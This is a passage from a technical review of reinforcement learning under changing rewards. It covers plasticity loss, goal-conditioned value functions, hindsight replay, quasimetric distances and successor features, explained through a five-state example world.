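None of these Atari experiments changed the reward function, but they show that a critic can become worse at learning while training on a single reward. The digit experiment shows the same effect when the targets change outright. A designer who changes the reward can reasonably expect the critic to have difficulty learning the new one, particularly if the old reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The degree of difficulty depends on the size of the network and how often rewards occurred during training.

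### Later work on plasticity

Researchers have since found several kinds of damage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2023 work by Lyle and colleagues that identified units stuck at zero, growing weights and falling feature rank as distinct mechanisms that don't always occur together. It also covers the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to early experience. In one 2022 experiment, 100 steps of excessive training at the start harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of steps. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, links a subtler form of the problem to early targets, which have so little structure that the network memorises them. Training a new network to imitate the old one helped. Other remedies include periodically resetting part of the network.

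Researchers still do not agree on what causes loss of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms and a remedy that reweights training samples. Some months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measures correlate with the loss but nobody had clearly identified its causes. They found that the amount of randomness in the agent's actions significantly affects plasticity.

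Slow learning late in training isn't proof of lost plasticity either. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying noise in the observations and actions. Plasticity loss was strongest early in training, and in the hardest noisy settings agents failed mainly because temporal-difference learning was unstable.

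### Critics pretrained on many robot tasks

A critic that has learned many tasks should have richer features than one that has learned a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a critic gives an agent a head start. The robots had to pick up objects in simulated homes. A large pretrained policy proposed 32 short sequences of actions at a time, and the robot carried out the one the critic scored highest. The policy stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from the critic.

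A critic pretrained on 64 tasks, made up of eight objects in eight scenes each, began with a substantially higher success rate on new tasks than a fresh critic. Training then alternated between collecting attempts and updating the critic. After one round the fresh critic had caught up, and the pretrained one trailed from then on, both on tasks with familiar objects in unseen scenes and on tasks with unseen objects.

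Korniak and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one possible explanation and leave the cause to future work. This explanation fits the results, since the critic's knowledge was useful from the start and only its further learning was poor. But unstable training could also be involved, because in their separate test on a different set of robot tasks, giving the critic more training steps per round sometimes made results worse. Testing how well the pretrained critic could fit random targets, as Lyle and colleagues did with Atari agents, would help distinguish these explanations. The new tasks changed the scenes and objects as well as the reward, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a new reward.

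The rest of the paper strongly supports using critics. Korniak and colleagues compared critic-guided training with filtered fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to imitate its own successful attempts. They used up to 144 training tasks, on which the original policy succeeded about 30% of the time. With enough tasks, the best critic-guided method beat the original policy by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and 39 points on unseen objects, far more than filtered fine-tuning did. A critic could also transfer without any change to the policy. With the policy fixed, success at picking up wine bottles, which were never in the training set, rose from 24% to 44% when the training tasks grew to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

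This generalisation didn't extend to LIBERO, a set of tasks with much less in common. Training on up to 64 tasks there didn't improve performance on unseen ones, although the critic did much less harm than filtered fine-tuning. These tests measured how useful a critic is on a new task before it trains on that task, whereas the comparison with a fresh critic measured how well it continues to learn. A critic can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

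*SEEQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which pretraining also helped after further training. Its critic, SeeQ, starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It trains on about 40,000 recorded episodes from 131 tasks for two-armed robots, and then on recordings of the target task. SeeQ first names the current subtask in words, such as grasping an object, and then predicts the value for that subtask alone, so it doesn't have to predict success minutes ahead.

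On real robots, using SeeQ to choose among eight proposed action sequences raised the success rate on all four test tasks. The number of successes in 24 trials of hanging up a shirt was as follows.

| Critic | Successes out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 10 |
| SeeQ without robot pretraining | 8 |
| Smaller critic trained only on this task | 16 |
| SeeQ with robot pretraining | 22 |

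The difference between 22 and 8 is too large to be luck, though the difference between 22 and 16 might partly be. Pretraining clearly helped SeeQ, but not necessarily because the critic had learned other tasks' values. The vision-language model had never seen robot actions, and Singh and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the images without robot pretraining. On recordings not used in training, the critic without robot pretraining was about 3.5 times as sensitive to small changes in the images as the pretrained critic.

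The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. SeeQ is a very large network that learned the new task from a fixed set of recordings, while the critic in Korniak's study was a small network that kept training on new attempts. The names of the subtasks also gave SeeQ a second training signal. Lyle and colleagues found that large networks with rich training signals were less prone to capacity loss, which would favour SeeQ. However, nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

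### Bounding the new values with the old ones

Instead of training an old critic further, an agent can keep its values as they are and work out what they imply about the new reward. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, do this for cases where the new reward is a known function of old ones. (Successor features, a different route to transfer, need the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.)

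Suppose the new reward is the sum of two old ones, R₁ + R₂. For each old reward, the agent has stored Q*, the value of each action under the best policy, and Qᵐⁱⁿ, its value under the worst. No policy can earn more on the sum than the best possible results on the two parts added together, so Q₁* + Q₂* is an upper bound on the new Q*. The best policy for R₁ earns at least the worst possible result on R₂, so Q₁* + Q₂ᵐⁱⁿ is a lower bound. Q₂* + Q₁ᵐⁱⁿ is also a lower bound, by the same argument, and the agent uses the higher of the two.

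One of their test worlds is a grid where an episode ends when the agent reaches a place that pays 1 dollar, a place that pays 1 euro, or a place that pays 0.6 of each. An agent that values both currencies equally should go to the third place, which is worth 1.2 in total. Ignoring the discount, the initial upper bound is 1 + 1 = 2 and the initial lower bound is 1 + 0 = 1. The method then tightens these bounds by working backwards from the final moves. A move into the dollar location is worth exactly 1 and a move into the mixed one exactly 1.2, and these values limit the values of the moves that lead there. If one action's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, the agent can rule out the first action before taking any steps under the new reward.

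Vora and Zhang prove that this method never rules out an optimal action if the initial bounds are correct. In tests averaged over 30 runs, their agent learned faster than one starting from scratch and one starting from successor features, but the advantage shrank as actions had more possible outcomes. For nonlinear combinations of rewards, such as the cube of R₁ + R₂, they have only approximate bounds, which could rule out the best action, though the method still helped in tests. The journal version, *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Vora and Zhang, 2026), proves that the method reduces the amount of experience needed.

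But working backwards requires a list of the states each action can lead to. In a deterministic world, that list is the whole transition function. Vora and Zhang report that in such worlds the bounds often converged to the exact new values with no further learning. However, an ordinary planner with the same list and the new reward could have calculated those values without the old ones. The old values add information when actions have random outcomes and the agent knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

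The method also can't help when the reward moves from C to D and the agent has learned only the reward in C. The old reward is 0 in both D and E, so any function of it gives D and E the same new reward.

### Permanent and transient values

Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, divide the value function itself into two parts, V = Vᴾ + Vᵀ. The transient part Vᵀ learns quickly from the temporal-difference error of the combined estimate. The permanent part Vᴾ moves slowly towards the combined estimate:

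Vᵀ(s) ← Vᵀ(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Vᴾ(s) ← Vᴾ(s) + ᾱ [V(s) − Vᴾ(s)]

Here α and ᾱ are the fast and slow learning rates. After updating the permanent part, the agent resets the transient part or lets it decay.

Suppose the reward in the five-state world alternates between C and D, staying equally long in each, and the agent is evaluating a policy of always going right from A. If the permanent and transient parts are each stored in a table, the permanent values would settle around the average of the two value functions, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1 and 0 for states A to E. While the reward is in C, the transient part adds 1 to the value of C and subtracts 1 from the value of D. When the reward moves, the agent discards these corrections and starts again from the average.

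Anand and Precup mainly change their earlier version by giving the two parts different features. They prove that both parts still converge when the values are weighted sums of features and the policy is fixed. In a chain of seven states with a large reward at one end and a small one at the other, they swapped the rewards every 50 episodes, and their agent adjusted within five episodes. The transient part's single feature helped, because it already reflected where the reward had been in the first task.

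For larger problems, the permanent part is a neural network and the transient part is a lookup table that shares some information between similar observations. In a test with photographs as observations, the best action changed every 100,000 steps without warning. The two-part agent recovered quickly, while an ordinary Q-network recovered slowly. Adding continual backpropagation, a method for preserving plasticity, to the Q-network made no difference. So even if lost plasticity explains the result in Korniak's robot study, restoring it might not be enough to make a critic adapt quickly.

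The two-part agent also learned faster in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements. It reached an average return of 15 within 150 million steps, while the ordinary network needed over 200 million. The game's reward rules don't change, so this result is evidence of faster learning in general but provides little evidence about learning when rewards change.

The permanent values are most useful when new rewards resemble old ones. In the alternating example, they would not help with a reward in E, because E's average value is 0. Even when an old reward returns, the agent has to learn from experience which reward applies, because neither part of the value function takes the current reward as an input.

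## Can a value function take the goal as an input?

An agent could keep a separate value function for each reward that might matter, so that it doesn't have to relearn its values whenever the reward changes. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, built a robot that learned this way. They observed that a value function predicts something about the future, and that mathematically it doesn't have to be the agent's actual reward. In a game, for example, if you count 1 for every move instead of rewarding a win, the same learning rule predicts how many moves are left.

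Four functions define what Sutton and colleagues call a general value function. They are a policy π, a reward r(s), a terminal reward z(s), and a function γ(s) that gives the probability that the count continues when the agent arrives in state s. The value of taking action a in state s is the expected value of

G = r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the states that follow and T is the step at which the count stops. Only the count stops, and the robot carries on with whatever it was doing. None of the four functions has to match the robot's real task.

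In the Horde architecture, each question has its own small learner, called a demon. A prediction demon evaluates a given policy, while a control demon searches for the policy that maximizes the demon's own reward. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, but all the demons learn from the same stream of experience. They do this through off-policy learning, in which each demon learns from the short stretches where the robot's actions match what the demon's policy would have done.

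The robot, the Critterbot, had three wheels and many sensors. One prediction demon learned how long the robot would take to reach a wall if it kept driving forward. Another learned how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, and corrected its predictions when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet to mid-air and then to a wooden floor. Eight control demons, each learning to maximise a different sensor's reading, all found nearly optimal policies after 100,000 steps in which the robot spun at random. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps, so learning eight policies took only four times as long as learning one. The follow-up, *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012), reports that a robot had by then learned thousands of predictions accurately in real time, though all about one policy.

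Horde keeps a lot of knowledge that a value function for one reward would lose. But each demon learns its own weights, so a demon for one waypoint doesn't help the robot reach another a metre away. If nobody created a demon for some goal, the robot has no values for it.

### One function for every goal

Schaul and colleagues replaced the collection of demons with a single function, V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g), that takes the goal as an input. They call it a universal value function approximator. The goal can in principle stand for any reward function, but in most of their experiments it was a target state.

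In the five-state world, let the reward be 1 for each step in the target state g. In the twin world, "down" leads to E instead of D. The agent has a real choice only at A, where the values are:

| Goal g | Q(A, right, g) | Q(A, down, g) | Q(A, down, g) in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the reward in C, "down" was worth 0 in both worlds, so the agent's values were the same in both. Now Q(A, down, D) = 1 and Q(A, down, E) = 0 in the original world, and these values are swapped in the twin. When the designer moves the target from C to D, the agent looks up a different row and goes down, without further training.

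A table like this is impractical in a large world, because it needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A network has to fill in most of the entries by generalising. Schaul and colleagues mainly used a two-stream architecture, in which one network turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), called an embedding, and another turns the goal into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. A simple function, usually the dot product, combines the two embeddings into a value.

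Two numbers per embedding are enough for the choice at A. Let φ be (0.5, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "down", and let ψ be (1, 0) for B and C, (0, 1) for D and (0, 0) for E. The dot products reproduce every value in the table for the original world. B and C can share an embedding because an agent at A should do the same thing for both.

Schaul and colleagues trained the two networks in two stages. They put the known values in a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then factorised it to get a target embedding for each state and each goal. They then trained one network to map states to their embeddings and the other to map goals to theirs. In a small grid with lava, this was about ten times faster than training both networks together directly on the values. In Four Rooms, a few numbers per embedding were enough for optimal behaviour, although more would have made the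 values more accurate.

The value function generalised much better to unseen goals scattered among the training goals than to goals in a new region. When the training goals were a random half of the states in a lava grid, the networks estimated values for the other half well enough to be useful. In Four Rooms, Schaul and colleagues trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24%, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. Even that score depended on the agent having already seen the fourth room's states as starting points, because the two networks shared features.

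These experiments used correct values as training data, which a real agent doesn't have. Schaul and colleagues also tried learning from experience, first by training demons and factorising their estimates. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, they trained on the values of 29 demons and got plausible maps of value for five other pellets. They also tried bootstrapping directly:

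Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + η [r_g + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]

Here r_g is the reward under goal g. The agent applies this update to a past transition and a randomly chosen goal, which need not be the goal it was pursuing at the time. Learning this way was prone to instability, so the form of the output had to be restricted. The agent then generalised well from about a quarter of the possible pairs of state and goal, but its behaviour wasn't optimal.

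### Learning from failed attempts

Another problem with choosing goals at random is that, in a large world, the agent reaches almost none of them, so nearly every reward is 0. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent rewarded only for matching the target will almost certainly never get a reward.

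Their solution is to pretend afterwards that the agent was aiming for what it actually achieved. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a goal g and let the agent pursue it for an episode.
2. Store each transition in the replay buffer together with g and the reward under g.
3. Store the same transition again with a goal g′ that the agent reached in that episode, and with the reward under g′.
4. Update Q(s, a, g) on a random sample from the buffer, and repeat.

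Suppose the agent in the five-state world starts at A with the goal C, but explores by going down. The episode is A, D, D, D, and under goal C every reward is 0. When the agent stores the episode again with D as the goal, each step in D has a reward of 1. Replaying the steps from D to D raises the value of D under goal D towards 2, and replaying the step from A to D raises Q(A, down, D) towards 0.5 × 2 = 1. An agent trained only on goal C would learn almost nothing from this episode. The method can't relabel an episode with E as the goal, because no episode reaches E. It can learn that E is out of reach only from failed attempts to reach it.

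Step 3 works because the goal affects what the agent does but not what its actions lead to. It also requires a rule for computing the reward under any goal, which is easy to write when the goal is a position.

A standard Q-network solved the bit problem for up to 13 bits without hindsight and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks, but with hindsight it solved all three almost perfectly. Choosing g′ from a few later states in the same episode worked best. On a real robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in the observed box position.

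The agents controlling the arm failed every task, with or without hindsight, when they were rewarded for moving the object closer to its target instead of only for success. Some learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push reduced their reward. Agents trained on many target positions also learned faster than agents trained on one, even when only one target mattered.

### Mistaking luck for skill

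Relabelling can go wrong when actions have random outcomes. Suppose A had a third action, "leap", that lands in C, D or E with equal probability. The true value of "leap" for the goal C is 0.5 × 2 × ⅓ = 0.33, so "right" is better, with a value of 0.5.

Now suppose the agent leaps three times with each of the goals C, D and E, landing once in each of the three places. It stores each leap twice, once under the original goal and once under the place where it landed. Six of the stored leaps have C as their goal. Three of these were attempts at C, one of which succeeded, and the other three are the leaps that landed in C, which all count as successes. With four successes in six, the agent estimates the value as 0.5 × 2 × ⅔ = 0.67. It will therefore leap when it should go right, and miss C two times out of three.

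Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove a general version of this. If any finite world is given an extra action that sends the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there, hindsight replay will overestimate that action for every goal. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that hindsight replay is unbiased in deterministic worlds where every goal is reachable from every starting state. If an action always has the same outcome, selecting episodes by outcome can't make it look more reliable than it is. This helps explain the method's success with robot arms in simulation.

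The bias can be corrected. Blier and Ollivier derive learning rules that are unbiased even when outcomes are random. These rules give noisier estimates, and they are less efficient than hindsight replay when the environment is deterministic. *USHER* (2022) keeps the relabelling but reweights the samples to cancel the bias, which raised success rates in several environments with random outcomes.

### Goals as outputs

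Hindsight replay uses only a few goals per transition, although each transition contains information about every goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) returns to Horde's idea of learning about every goal at every step. Its network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs the values of all actions for all goals at once. On a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, LEO was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling every transition with all 512 goals would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

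The goals ranged from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. LEO did better overall than networks that take the goal as an input, mostly because it made progress on hard goals, but it was often worse on easy ones. A network that receives the goal at the start can use all its computation for that goal, while LEO computes outputs for all 512 goals and uses only one.

Matthews and colleagues got the best results by training both kinds of network on the same experience. For example, the network with the goal as an input never learned to collect a piece of coal on its own. In the combined agent, LEO learned to do this early but clumsily, and its occasional successes gave the other network enough examples to become good at it. The advantage was small in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. With a simulated four-legged robot, LEO beat the alternatives in a small maze and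 roughly matched hindsight replay in a larger one.

LEO needs a fixed list of goals, so it has no values for goals outside that list. Taking the goal as an input makes it possible to generalise to new goals, but the network learns less from each step.

### Contrastive and distance-based methods

Some methods don't use explicit rewards. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes contrastive reinforcement learning as training a network to distinguish states that came later in the same episode from states picked at random. After the action "right" in state A, state C appears later and D doesn't, so the network learns to give C a high score and D a low one. The scores work as value estimates based on complete recorded futures. According to *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method then takes a single policy improvement step, so it doesn't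 repeatedly re-evaluate the better policies it finds.

Distance-based methods learn how many steps it takes to get from s to g. If the world is deterministic and each step costs 1, the smallest possible number of steps, d(s, g), is a quasimetric. This means that d(s, s) = 0, and that a detour through a third state w can never be shorter than the best direct route:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction. In the five-state world, C is two steps from A, but no path leads from C back to A.

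*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) explains how a 2023 method called quasimetric reinforcement learning finds these distances. The network's design guarantees that its outputs satisfy the inequality above. Training then pushes all pairs of states as far apart as possible, while keeping d(s, s′) at most 1 whenever the data contain a step from s to s′.

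Suppose the data contain the steps from A to B, B to C and A to D. The inequality limits the distance from A to C to 1 + 1 = 2, and training pushes it up to exactly 2. The distance from A to D goes to 1. No step in the data limits the distance from A to E, so it keeps growing, which is correct for a state the agent can't reach. But if the agent had never tried "down", the distance from A to D would keep growing too, and D would look just as unreachable as E. The method finds the true distances only when the data cover enough of the possible steps.

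Yamada and colleagues add information about what an agent can achieve by combining movements. A car can't move directly sideways, for example, but it can shift to the side by turning and driving back and forth. Their method estimates which changes are possible within a short time and limits how steeply the learned distance can rise in those directions. On OGBench, a standard benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed recordings, the method mostly outperformed earlier quasimetric methods and matched or beat other recent methods on many tasks.

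Long routes remain difficult because each long-range estimate depends on shorter ones that may still be wrong. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) addresses this by learning the short-range estimates first. It gives a reward of 1 only on first reaching the goal, so the best value is V = γᵈ, where γ is the discount and d is the number of steps on the shortest route. Multiplying the values of two legs of that route therefore gives the value of the whole route. For example, if the discount is 0.5 and the shortest route from A to C takes one step to B and another to C, each leg has a value of 0.5 and the whole route has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

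Their method repeatedly halves a recorded route down to single steps, then learns the pieces from shortest to longest. A route of 1,000 steps needs about ten rounds of combination, where step-by-step bootstrapping could need 1,000. Because the recorded route may not be the shortest, a second training objective joins pieces of different recordings. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, the method raised the best average score from 55 to 64. This is a clear improvement, but the agents still fail often, even though they face familiar worlds and receive their goals in the simplest possible form.

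### Goals from video, and goals the agent chooses

Relabelling also lets a model learn from recordings that contain no rewards. In July 2026 the robotics company Pantograph described Pan, a model with 4 billion parameters that plays Minecraft, in *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*. A later frame of a video serves as the goal for the earlier part, and the model learns roughly how likely the player is to reach that frame. It also learns to predict the next frame for a player who is heading for the goal. Neither task requires knowing which buttons the player pressed. The model learns actions afterwards, from a smaller dataset that includes them.

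A value function is normally defined for one policy, but the videos show players of very different ability, so Pan has to infer from the video how skilled the player is. Predicting the next frame from a later one could also, in principle, introduce hindsight bias, because a video that ends in a lucky find doesn't show how many similar searches failed.

The user gives Pan a picture of the desired result, such as a longer wall or a house with a wooden floor. Pantograph reports that Pan can build structures, fight monsters and search for particular objects, without having trained specifically on any of the test goals. Alex, one of the company's founders, said in an online discussion that Pan was trained on about 500,000 hours of video and is much less consistent than the hand-programmed characters in ordinary games. Pan is good evidence that goal-conditioned values can be learned from video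 on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they generalise to truly new goals, since so much footage must include many scenes that resemble the tests.

Pan doesn't yet understand language, but other agents can be given a goal in a sentence. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four general-purpose agents that were instructed to defeat the game's final dragon and did so in just over 27 hours by writing and debugging 2,783 programs. So a goal-conditioned value function isn't the only way to get an agent to pursue a goal it receives after training.

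An agent can also set its own practice goals. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) motivates this with the idea that an agent has completely mastered its environment if it can get from any state to any reachable state. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) let agents choose goals from their past observations, without external rewards. The agents learned to solve tasks in about the same training time as agents with ordinary rewards, and a user could then direct them to any observation they had made.

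Their average success rate improved and became stable, but performance on individual goals did not. Åström and colleagues attribute this to the agent valuing all goals equally, so training does nothing to preserve its performance on any particular one. A robot could therefore have a good average over thousands of locations and still not reach its charging dock reliably.

### What a target state can't express

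These methods still use a reward function, but the goal selects it from a family of functions that share one form, such as 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly describes goal-conditioned learning as a simplified class of problems. Someone must also decide what counts as reaching the target. This is trivial when states are listed in a table, but two camera images of the same tidy room will almost never match exactly. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* notes that researchers often write this test by hand or rely on a chosen measure of visual similarity, and proposes learning the test instead.

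A single target state is often too specific to serve as a goal. For example, many arrangements of a kitchen count as having washed the dishes. In Craftax, every episode generates a new world, so a target observation from an old episode would be useless. Matthews and colleagues instead define goals as conditions, such as having five pieces of wood. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* relabels episodes with sets of acceptable states for the same reason. Andrychowicz and colleagues had already allowed a goal to specify only some properties of a state.

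Even a set of acceptable end states doesn't specify how to get there. If two routes to the dock take equally long and one crosses a freshly painted floor, the goal "be at the dock" gives both the same value. The designer could add "no footprints on the floor" to the description of the end state, but would have to anticipate the problem. An instruction never to enter a certain room is harder to express this way, because a robot that went through the room can end up in the same state as one that went around it. The state would need to include a record of where the robot had been.

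Trade-offs cause a different problem. Suppose the designer rewards the agent with 1 for each step in C and 1 for each step in D. The agent has learned that, from A, C is worth 0.5 and D is worth 1. The sum is 1.5, but the agent can't go both ways, so the most it can earn is 1. The sum is too high because each value comes from the best policy for that goal alone. Values for a single fixed policy can be added. For example, an agent that always goes down gets 0 from C and 1 from D, and its value for the combined reward is 1.

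## Can predictions of the future be stored apart from the reward?

When the policy is fixed, the reward doesn't affect which states the agent visits, so the value function for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their value functions. An agent could therefore record how much time its policy will spend in each state and apply a reward later. Dayan (1993) introduced this record, called the successor representation, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*.

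For a policy π, the entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted time the agent will spend in s′ if it starts in s:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

Here 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. In the five-state world, take the policy of always going right from A. The agent is in A now, which counts as 1. It will be in B after one step, which counts as 0.5 because the discount is 0.5. From the second step on it will be in C for ever, which counts as ¼ + ⅛ + … = 0.5. It never visits D or E. The full table is:

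| Starting in | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Time in D | Time in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 2, which is the discounted length of the whole future.

The value of a state is the sum of the predicted time in each state multiplied by that state's reward. With a reward of 1 in C, A is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the designer moves the reward to B, A is still worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Each answer takes one multiplication, and the agent doesn't have to learn anything new about the world. The same row gives the value for a reward of 3 in B and a penalty of 1 in C, which is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

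*Reward Bases* has a short derivation of why this always works. Let r be the list of rewards for all states, and let P hold the transition probabilities under the policy. The expected reward is r now, Pr after one step and P²r after two, so

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r = Mr

The reward is the last factor in every term, so it factors out, leaving M. M also equals (I − γP)⁻¹, the matrix in Lyle and colleagues' analysis of critics.

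An agent can learn M by temporal-difference learning. When it moves from s to s′, it corrects the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + η [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

where 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the position of s and 0 elsewhere. This is the ordinary value update with "the agent is in s" in place of the reward, and it works just as well if nothing in the world pays anything. It also means that every column of M is a value function. The column for C contains 0.5, 1, 2, 0 and 0, which was the original value table for a reward in C. In the terms of the Horde robot, M is a set of demons, one for each state, that all make predictions about the same policy.

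The price is memory. Five states need 25 numbers instead of 5, and 10,000 states would need 100 million.

### The policy inside the predictions

If the reward moves to D, the value computed for A is 0, because the row for A has a 0 in the column for D. That value is correct for an agent that always goes right from A, since it will never collect the reward. But the best policy goes down and earns 1.

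Predictions can therefore be separated from rewards for judging a fixed policy, but not for finding the best one. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes this to the way M mixes the current policy with the transition function. Together they determine which states follow which, and M records only the combined result. An agent that always goes right would learn the same M in the twin world, where "down" leads to E. M has therefore lost the information about where "down" leads, as the value table for a reward in C had.

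The agent can do somewhat better by storing a row for each action in each state, calculated as if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. The row for "down" at A is then 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. With the reward in D, "down" is worth 1 and "right" is worth 0, so the agent goes down. The rows also differ between the twin worlds, as long as the agent has tried "down" at least once.

But it corrects only the first decision. Suppose the designer adds an entrance in front of A. From the entrance, "forward" leads to A, and "aside" leads to a side room where the agent stays and gets 0.1 per step. The reward of 1 is still in D. Going forward and then down is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while going aside is worth 0.1. But the stored row for "forward" was learned from an agent that goes right at A, so it contains no time in D and gives "forward" a value of 0, and the agent goes aside. If the agent kept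 updating M under its improved policy, the row for "forward" would eventually include the time in D, but that is the slow relearning the method was supposed to avoid.

### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) addressed the table's size and its dependence on one policy.

To make the table smaller, they describe each step by a short list of features φ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

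r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The weights w are the only thing that changes from task to task. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features,

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

where φₜ is the list of features at step t. The weights come out of the sum just as the rewards came out of the bracket, so Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. One of Barreto and colleagues' examples is a business whose production lines are stable but whose prices fluctuate. The successor features would be the expected output of each product, and the weights would be the prices. When prices change, the business can revalue its production plan without forecasting the output again.

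If there is one feature per state, ψ is the successor representation. With fewer features, ψ is smaller, and a neural network can learn it for worlds with too many states to list. The agent can estimate the weights by ordinary regression from examples of steps and their rewards.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted-sum assumption isn't restrictive in principle, because one of the features could be the reward itself. But a reward can be made a feature only if it is known when the features are chosen. Suppose the five-state agent has two features, "in C" and "in D". The weights (1, 0) put the reward in C, (0, 1) put it in D, and no weights put it in E. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fallback, which is to choose the weights that minimise the average squared error. For a reward in E, those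 weights are (0, 0), so the agent would behave as if there were no reward.

So choosing the features partly decides which tasks the agent can be given, though it restricts the agent much less than choosing a single reward would. A follow-up by Barreto and others, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), loosens this restriction somewhat. It proves that an agent can have performance guarantees even on tasks whose rewards aren't weighted sums of the features, and it shows that the rewards of training tasks can serve as the features.

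### A library of policies

To reduce the dependence on one policy, the agent keeps successor features for several. Typically these are the best policies for tasks it has already learned. When it gets a new task, it estimates w and multiplies every stored ψ by it, which shows how well each old policy would do on the new task. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies:

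π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. In the five-state world, a library with "always right" and "always down" is enough for any reward, since A is the only state where the agent has a choice. The method also avoids adding up values from different policies, because each stored ψ describes a single policy.

The resulting policy can be better than every policy in the library. For example, the library might hold two policies for the world with the entrance. One goes forward and then right, and the other goes aside but would go down if it were in A. With a reward of 1 per step in D and 0.1 in the side room, the first policy earns 0 from the entrance and the second earns 0.1. But the second policy's successor features for "forward" include the trip down to D, so "forward" is worth 0.5. The agent goes forward, then down, and earns 0.5.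 With only the first policy in the library, the agent would have gone aside as before.

Richard Bellman had shown that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under its current policy ends up with a policy at least as good. The same reasoning covers several policies. Taking the best action now, and then following whichever old policy is best from there, can't be worse than following any single old policy from the start. Making the same choice again at the next step can't reduce the return either. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, Barreto and colleagues prove that

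Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

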